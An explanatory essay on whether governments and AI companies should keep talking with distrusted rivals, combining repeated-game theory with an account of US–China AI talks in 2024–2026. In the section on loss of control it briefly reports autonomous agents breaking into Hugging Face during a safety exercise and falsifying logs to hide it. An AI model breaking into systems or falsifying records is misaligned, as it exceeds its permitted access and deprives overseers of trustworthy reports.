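# Whether to give up diplomacy with rival AI states and companies in favour of hostility

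## The choice between talking, pressure and hostility

Governments, AI companies and AI safety campaigners all have to deal with parties they distrust that are building advanced AI. Some of these are states, above all the United States and China, where the most capable AI companies are based. Others are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Those dealing with them can keep talking, combine talks with pressure, or cut contact and rely on coercion. Public argument often reduces this choice to being soft or hard on the other side, which poorly describes what the participants disagree about.

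### Why one party's AI concerns another

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four ways advanced AI could end in catastrophe: misuse, loss of control, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of an authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, but people who oppose a halt share many of these concerns.

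Misuse means using a model to do harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking a bank's computers. Borders give little protection against it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicts that Chinese models will catch up soon. Most Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download and alter. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that this makes it hard to keep the original developer's safeguards in place.

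Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. Mild cases have already occurred. The American broadcaster VOA relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The severe case involves superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Barnett and Scher think human extinction the likely result if anyone builds it soon, which is a much more disputed claim. (Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official document may mean nothing more than AI.)

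Competition for military advantage makes cooperation harder. Two rivals may both want to keep a dangerous model from terrorists, but each also wants better models than the other for its own forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China can more easily use AI to threaten the United States as the American lead shrinks.

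How much cooperation looks possible depends largely on which of these fears drives the other government. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing acts mainly from fear of falling further behind. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the first official AI talks in 2024, also remembers the Chinese side seeking geopolitical advantage. But he says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that some Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Both men are inferring China's motives from its conduct, partly at the same meeting.

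### Four terms

Computing power is the capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. Deterrence means threatening consequences severe enough that the other side decides not to act. It fails if the other side doubts the threat or cannot tell what would trigger it.

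Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that the other side is keeping an agreement. It is the hardest of the four to achieve for AI. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of the warship tonnage that naval treaties once limited, and that a compliant research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful about verification through chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, so a large project is fairly visible for now, though they warn that this could change.

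### A scale of stances

The possible stances range from the closest cooperation to open attack. A channel here means a standing way for two parties to contact each other, and it commits neither of them to concessions.

- Joint work. Governments pool their research or testing. In November 2024 a broad range of countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research on AI risks and develop common testing practices. China was not among them, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.
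- Talks without commitments. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase that appears in both governments' announcements, as ChinaTechNews.com's staff show in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).
- Talks with pressure. Presidents Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen in November 2026, only days after Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
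- Emergency contact only. The two sides keep a line open for crises and use it for nothing else. The classic instrument is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963, although those two governments had embassies and other talks as well. Its AI counterpart is an incident channel, reserved for warning the other side of a serious AI accident or attack.
- Coercion without contact, or pure hostility. One party imposes costs and refuses to talk. Complete examples between great powers are hard to find. A partial one dates from 2022, when China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, an episode that Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls. Ending the contact was itself the penalty. Going cold is a convenient name for this: ending or refusing contact as the standard response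 to distrust or a broken promise.
- Sabotage or force. For AI the example is a proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance.

A government can choose among the same stances when it deals with a company. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control order that restricted foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public. The government later lifted the controls on that model but kept them on the more capable one, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The order put pressure on Anthropic but fell well short of breaking off relations. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to go much further by reining in the frontier developers, pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence.

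### Three decisions

The scale is convenient, but it combines three separate decisions: whether to keep contact, whether to make concessions, and whether to apply pressure. A concession gives the other side something of value, such as chips, a limit on one's own development, or access to a model. (Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos.) Pressure means harming the other side or withholding something it wants. A state can threaten sabotage while keeping an ambassador in the rival's capital, a combination that doesn't fit well anywhere on the scale.

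A party can talk without conceding anything. The R Street Institute recommends discussing shared concerns and setting up ways to manage a crisis, but signing no enforceable limits. MacCarthy and Schonander are much friendlier to cooperation, but propose a similar format for a different reason. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and contain the risks, with neither side's conduct depending on the other's. They think it is too early to demand mutual restraint because the two governments have not yet restored a minimum of trust.

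Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already thought this wise for its own reasons, so the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the same statement as the product of a year of "grinding diplomacy". Both accounts can be true, because getting two rivals to say something in public can take a year even when neither has to change its policy.

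Talking risks giving things away by accident, so Singer would limit the topics discussed. The two sides could compare how to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into the models.

Concessions need not come out of AI safety talks. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026) describes how President Trump began in December 2025 to allow the chip company Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China, on condition that the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Objecting to that concession does not settle whether American and Chinese officials should be able to telephone each other about a runaway AI agent.

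Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reports the hawks' complaint that long negotiations stall any change to the status quo, which is probably what Beijing wants in some fields. If Washington held back new export controls to keep the talks friendly, it would have made a concession without signing anything. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to contact, though a government can avoid the problem by not letting the talks determine how much pressure it applies.

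The counterpart may also refuse to keep the three decisions apart. By Singer's account, Chinese officials came to the 2024 talks hoping to get export controls lifted. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has since warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Analysts at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, fear that restrictions and counter-restrictions could undermine the dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new American curbs, so contact can survive some pressure. But that is only one case, and both leaders also had a trade truce to protect.

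### Who stands where

Among those who favour cooperation, Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt frontier development together, and eventually to do so. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane has proposed a global governance system that could include China, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reports. The Center for American Progress expects no treaty but wants the US and Chinese governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

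A larger group favours narrow talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want a technical exchange, and Singer wants one limited to extreme risks, without trading chips for safety promises. The Center for a New American Security wants measures to prevent military accidents. Kimmel would start with low-cost information sharing on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Others put more weight on rivalry but still accept talks. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods while the United States and China continue to compete. McGuire would limit dialogue to safety and apply "maximum pressure" through export controls. Harding and Smith, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accept limited cooperation where it serves American interests but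 oppose any easing of chip controls.

Low expectations do not seem to turn people against talking. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six participants in Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries), to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, yet they broadly agreed with the other group that cooperation would be valuable. Thirteen people drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts are weak evidence, but their answers fit the published positions.

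Fewer people oppose cooperation outright, and most of those who do stop short of rejecting all talks. Michael Sobolik wants Trump to decouple the US and Chinese economies and deny China advanced chips "instead of chasing a deal", but his essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*, does not discuss an AI channel. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic call hopes of AI cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party "a fool's errand", but they conclude that China should have to earn cooperation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer to opposing the channel itself. He told Semafor he would be "very wary" of it because he expects it to involve theft of intellectual property. Fellow Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford were both open to talks, so the split does not follow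 party lines.

The closest thing to a case for refusing all contact is *China AI Trap*, which the commentator Gordon Chang wrote for the Gatestone Institute after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI. Chang rejects any AI agreement with China, even one to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and says the world should not welcome Beijing's willingness to talk. He argues that nobody could enforce such a promise, because no nuclear power would let foreigners read its code and vet every update. He also argues that China is behind in AI and would use the talks to gain access to American chips. These are reasons not to sign agreements or make concessions, but they have little force against an emergency line, which requires no code inspection and transfers no chips.

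## How to answer a broken promise: what game theory shows

In objecting that nobody could enforce an AI promise, Chang assumes that enforcement needs an inspector. Two rivals can also enforce a promise themselves, if each can make the other regret breaking it. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have compared ways of doing this since the 1950s. Their models are far too simple to predict what Beijing or OpenAI will do, but they help identify what someone has to assume to support a policy of permanent hostility or a forgiving one.

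### Three responses in one simple game

Suppose two rivals have each promised to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI development. Every year, each side either keeps its promise (cooperates) or breaks it for its own gain (defects), without knowing what the other is doing that year. The table shows the points one side earns. These are the usual textbook numbers and don't measure anything about AI.

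| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| This side cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| This side defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In any single year, a side earns more by defecting, whether its rival cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). But if both defect, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two RAND mathematicians who devised it in 1950.

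Repeating the game helps only if nobody knows when it will end. In a known final year, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both defect from the start. With no known end, a side that defects today risks losing the 3 points it would earn in each later year of cooperation. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ (delta), the weight a player gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.95, 3 points next year are worth 2.85 now.

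Each stance towards a distrusted rival has a rough equivalent in this game. Pure hostility corresponds to "always defect". Ending cooperation permanently after a broken promise corresponds to "grim trigger", which cooperates until the rival defects once, then defects for ever. Conditional cooperation corresponds to "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first year, then copies whatever the rival did the year before. The match is imperfect because the game covers only whether each side cooperates. A government that stopped cooperating would get the same payoffs in the game whether it kept its hotline open or cut it.

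A player who always defects can never be the sucker, but gives the rival no reason to cooperate either, so both end up with 1. Grim trigger can do better. Against a grim-trigger player, someone who keeps cooperating earns 3 every year, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). Someone who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation pays if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

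Tit for tat is a milder threat, because a rival that defects once can restore normal relations by cooperating through a single year of punishment. Over those two years it earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Tit for tat therefore also needs 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = 2/3, about 0.67, so it restrains only a rival who cares more about the future.

Tit for tat became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won. A survey, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, notes that a tit-for-tat player never defects first, answers every defection with one of its own, and resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. But it can't outscore its partner in any single match. It wins tournaments by scoring well across many matches, so its record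 won't persuade a government that cares only about staying ahead of one particular rival.

### What accidents do to each response

The analysis so far assumes that both players always do what they intend, which is doubtful with AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, and a foreign government hit by a similar breakout could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack.

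Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each player has a 5% chance per round of doing the opposite of what it intended. Both avoid an error with probability 0.95 × 0.95, about 0.90, so the first error comes after about 10 rounds on average. Between two grim-trigger players it ends cooperation for good. From then on they average about 1.15 points a round, exactly what two players earn if they are hostile from the beginning. (The figure is slightly above 1 because errors now make someone cooperate occasionally.)

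Two tit-for-tat players fall into a feud when one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first answers that retaliation, and they keep taking turns defecting. Only another error can break the pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over the long run the pair spends equal time in all four cells of the table and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. Rarer errors don't improve this long-run average, because feuds start less often but also last longer. They do help over a short period, since the first feud starts later.

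In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a remedy called generous tit for tat, which always rewards cooperation but forgives some defections at random. They set the share to forgive at the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). With the payoffs used here these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three. A rival who cheats once then gains 2 points but has a two-in-three chance of losing 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2. Any more generosity would make cheating profitable. The choice has to be random because a rival who knew which defections would go unpunished would commit those.

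With 5% errors, two generous players average about 2.86 points, nearly as much as if nobody made mistakes. The result does not seem to depend on the details of this game. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied players who take turns and also make mistakes, and found that forgiveness helps cooperation survive both errors and exploitation.

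An incident channel could serve part of the same purpose. These players cannot explain themselves, but a government whose AI system has escaped can telephone its rival to explain before the rival retaliates. A government that cheated deliberately would also claim an accident, so the call is most useful when it comes with some evidence.

### If the race may soon be over

Forgiveness brings its benefits over many rounds, and hawks can reply that an AI race won't have many. Suppose each year brings a 40% chance of deciding the race, after which the loser's opinion no longer matters. A player who used to give next year a weight of 0.95 should now multiply that by the 60% chance that the game continues, which gives 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. This is below the 0.67 required for tit for tat to deter cheating, and a more forgiving policy does even worse. Grim trigger still works, because it requires only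 0.5.

The 40% figure is invented, so it helps to know where the result changes. With a starting discount factor of 0.95, tit for tat fails once the yearly chance of the race being decided passes about 30%, and grim trigger fails at about 47%. Between those values there is a real argument for threatening to end cooperation permanently. Grim trigger's intolerance of accidents also does less harm in a short race. At 40% a year, an error would end the agreement before the race was decided only about one time in five. This doesn't favour pure hostility while grim trigger still works, because the threat deters a rival only if it has some cooperation to lose. Past 47%, no threat about future conduct can hold the agreement together, so always defecting makes sense in this game.

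But a round can be shorter than a year, since it lasts only until the other side notices cheating and responds. If that takes three months, the same race gives δ = 0.87 per round, which is high enough for tit for tat to work, even if it forgives almost one defection in four. Faster detection can therefore sustain conditional cooperation when time is short.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied detection in more realistic races, where two firms develop a technology that might destroy both their businesses. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't resume. If its rival would learn of the stop too slowly, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, but this can't happen if each sees the other's decision immediately. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*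 (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume. A longer delay between building a system internally and deploying it then makes cheating more attractive, because the firm can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms with middling trust may each want to see the other stop first, and somewhat faster detection reduces what each loses by waiting. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

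The calculation with δ also overstates how easily cooperation can be sustained, because it ignores the possibility that cheating changes who wins. Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a repeated game where artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks, may arrive in any round and end the contest. The country that reaches AGI first receives the larger prize. Grim trigger can still sustain restraint if steady development is beneficial enough before AGI arrives and reckless development is dangerous enough. A large prize for reaching AGI first, or a high chance that it arrives in the next round, makes restraint harder to sustain.

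### Fear, ambition and costly gestures

A player who copies a rival's last move doesn't need to know why the rival made it, but governments usually have a theory about the reason, and much depends on whether that theory is right. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and all can end up worse off even though none wanted to attack. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

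Jervis had earlier contrasted two explanations of hostile behaviour, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, the rival acts from fear, so threats confirm the fear and reassurance calms it. In the deterrence model, the rival acts from ambition, so concessions look like weakness and firmness works. A policy that suits one kind of rival can be disastrous with the other, and since both kinds build weapons, a build-up doesn't show which kind a rival is. McGuire thinks Beijing mainly fears falling further behind. If Jervis is right about fear, that view is hard to reconcile with McGuire's advice to apply maximum pressure, though the two could be consistent if the pressure comes with a believable offer to ease it.

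Two tit-for-tat players who have both started defecting will go on defecting unless one of them cooperates first, deliberately or by mistake. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way to do it deliberately. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites a similar step in return. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. The side that began keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, which limits what it can lose, and it answers any attempt to exploit the gesture with a measure no larger than the offence.

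A weakness of small steps is that a deceitful rival can take them too. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture builds trust when it requires a bigger sacrifice than a state planning to exploit the other side would make. Suppose a trustworthy state gets 5 points from mutual restraint and 1 from a race, so its rival's trust is worth 4 points to it. A deceitful state gets 4 from racing while the other side holds back and 2 when both race, so trust is worth only 2. Only the trustworthy state would give up 3 points to win trust, but both would give up 1, so a gesture that small reveals nothing. In AI, a speech about safety is too small a sacrifice to build trust, while halting a large training run where the rival can check it would probably be large enough.

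### Which game an AI race is

All the thresholds above assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player wants to defect even when certain that the other will cooperate. But Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. By Kydd's standard this is weak evidence, because they gave up nothing by saying it. But anyone who really would rather pause if all the others did is playing a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if sure that the other will too, and otherwise goes after rabbits.

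*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that the race between states is a stag hunt as well. It starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revises them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs is supposed to matter.

| Claim added at each step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
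| Starting point: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race greatly raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not gain lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation lowers the risks further | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The extra risks in the second row include AI takeover, misuse, and a preventive war by the side that expects to lose. A race also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. For the third row, they point out that a lead may not last, because a rival can steal a model or sabotage a data centre.

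Their argument depends more on the last row than they acknowledge. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the third row, but it still never does worse than holding back, because it earns the same if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that this is justified because cooperation reduces the dangers without adding to the risk of military escalation, but they leave open how likely cooperation on the necessary scale is.

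The order of the payoffs also doesn't determine how much trust the players need. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is the better bet if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. If the payoff for holding back alone drops from 0 to −10, because a defeated country might lose its independence, the game is still a stag hunt, but the required chance rises to about 85%. Two governments could therefore agree that they are in a stag hunt and still both race, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

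Abraham and colleagues, who cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, give a more conditional answer. In their one-round model, A and B are the values of reaching AGI first and second, x is a cautious country's chance of winning against one that accelerates, and c is the harm both suffer if anyone accelerates. Which game the countries are in depends on whether the benefit of racing alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that benefit is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in a stag hunt, where neither wants to accelerate first but each would follow the other.

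In their model, one reckless country already brings the full danger, but they acknowledge that two might bring more. The game can then become chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. If both sides lose 1 point when one country races and 4 points when both do, each would race against a cautious rival but give way to a determined one. Hostility has its clearest rationale here. A government that visibly commits itself to racing and refuses to discuss it may persuade the other to stop, although if both governments try this, both get the worst result.

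Several writers have tried to calculate how dangerous AI must be before a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at a probability of catastrophe of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to the rival because it compares racing alone with mutual restraint, and the rival wins in neither case. One commenter objected that leaders might value victory much more highly than this suggests if they hope that superintelligence will save them personally from ageing and death.

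*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a race in which one country can be ahead of the other. It assumes a 15% risk that a racing winner loses control. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each rival would pause even if the other raced. When the gap between the rivals is wide, the leader may pause for fear of disaster while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. American hawks worry about this outcome, and reassurance would not solve it.

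They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes. These are indirect evidence of how much risk a president would accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might instead come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

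In a bleaker model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why: leader and follower would suffer equally from a misaligned system, so the expected loss cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. This reasoning is sound if one assumes that somebody will build the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that assumption, arguing that no country is certain to race and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same. They take no position on what to do against an opponent who will race regardless.

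Some people would deny that there is a dilemma. If both sides think racing is safe enough, they prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, a situation called deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes such a game. Two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 points each if no disaster occurs, against 59 each for two who always play safe. Playing safe is therefore better for the pair only if the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations steadier by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI, when miscalculation is most likely.

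In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Nobody has measured which of these ranges the real race falls in, and the two sides may disagree about it. If Washington believes both sides do best when both hold back, while Beijing expects to win the race safely, or the reverse, goodwill alone invites exploitation. The more cautious government then has to be able to detect a breach and answer it quickly, even if it would never break the agreement first.

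## What US–China talks on AI have produced

Washington and Beijing have never agreed to limit AI development, so neither can have broken such an agreement. Since 2024 their talks have produced two statements about human control of military decisions, a dialogue, and a plan for an incident channel, which has no public start date. Official talks on AI lapsed for more than a year because the American president changed, not because of a quarrel.

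### Geneva, Lima and the lapse of 2025

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them with Seth Center, then the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House. China also sent officials from its science ministry and its economic planning commission. The delegations reached no agreement.

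American officials had publicly described modest aims. China-US Focus quotes Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, as hoping that an AI channel would let the two countries cooperate in some areas while competing in others. The delegations seem to have prepared to discuss different things. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

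Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a milder reading of China's motives. It suggests that Beijing treated the AI talks much like earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

If Beijing joined the talks only to get chips, it has little reason to continue once Washington refuses to trade them for safety promises, as the Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should. It may continue anyway if it also wanted a steadier relationship. Xi's willingness to meet Trump in November 2026, days after new American chip rules, fits this second explanation a little better. But Trump had approved some chip sales the year before, so Beijing may just have been hoping for more sales.

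In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kimmel mentions that the two governments had set up a working group on nuclear command and control that year. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the Shenzhen summit, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement covers a single decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, and both governments understand what that means. It leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that the humans making the decision rely on.

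Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department outlasted the change of administration in January 2025. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing. A dialogue that depends on a few people in one capital can evidently end without a dispute between the two countries. To guard against this, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends giving any new channel formal recognition, rules for renewal and lasting institutional support. The paper is by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

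### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Talks resumed when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on AI.

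Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. By Karson and Koh's account, he said officials would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. That would have meant June or July, but Kimmel still found few details of any dialogue shortly before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the two countries' negotiators did discuss AI during trade consultations just before Xi arrived. Diplomats had led the Chinese side in the Geneva talks, whereas AI now shared an agenda with tariffs. Kimmel would rather keep disputes such as export controls in the economic talks and out of the safety dialogue, which is harder when the same negotiators handle both.

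Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
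|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026) also reports that the Chinese side kept the ordinary term. The difference in wording is harmless as long as American officials mean AI in general, but either side could later use it as an excuse to argue that an incident falls outside the channel.

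The two accounts of AI are equally short and, apart from the names, nearly identical. Neither mentions Bessent's protocol on non-state actors, the testing of models, or any limit on what a country may build. Xinhua adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to Cooperativa, neither government's document mentions Taiwan, although a dispute over Taiwan led China to suspend several dialogues in 2022.

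The presidents' remarks suggest why the text contained so little. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. VOA reports that McGuire, who favours talks limited to safety, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

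### What was announced in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nine days earlier, Bessent had expected an exchange of testing methods, The Straits Times reported. Coverage of the summit describes no separate session of experts or officials. The presidents' own conversation may therefore have been the "exchange" that both governments had promised for November, which would have left little time for testing methods.

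On 20 November, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would draw up "some joint guardrails". He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, so this was at least a change in what he was willing to say. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

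Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These are different rules, because a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

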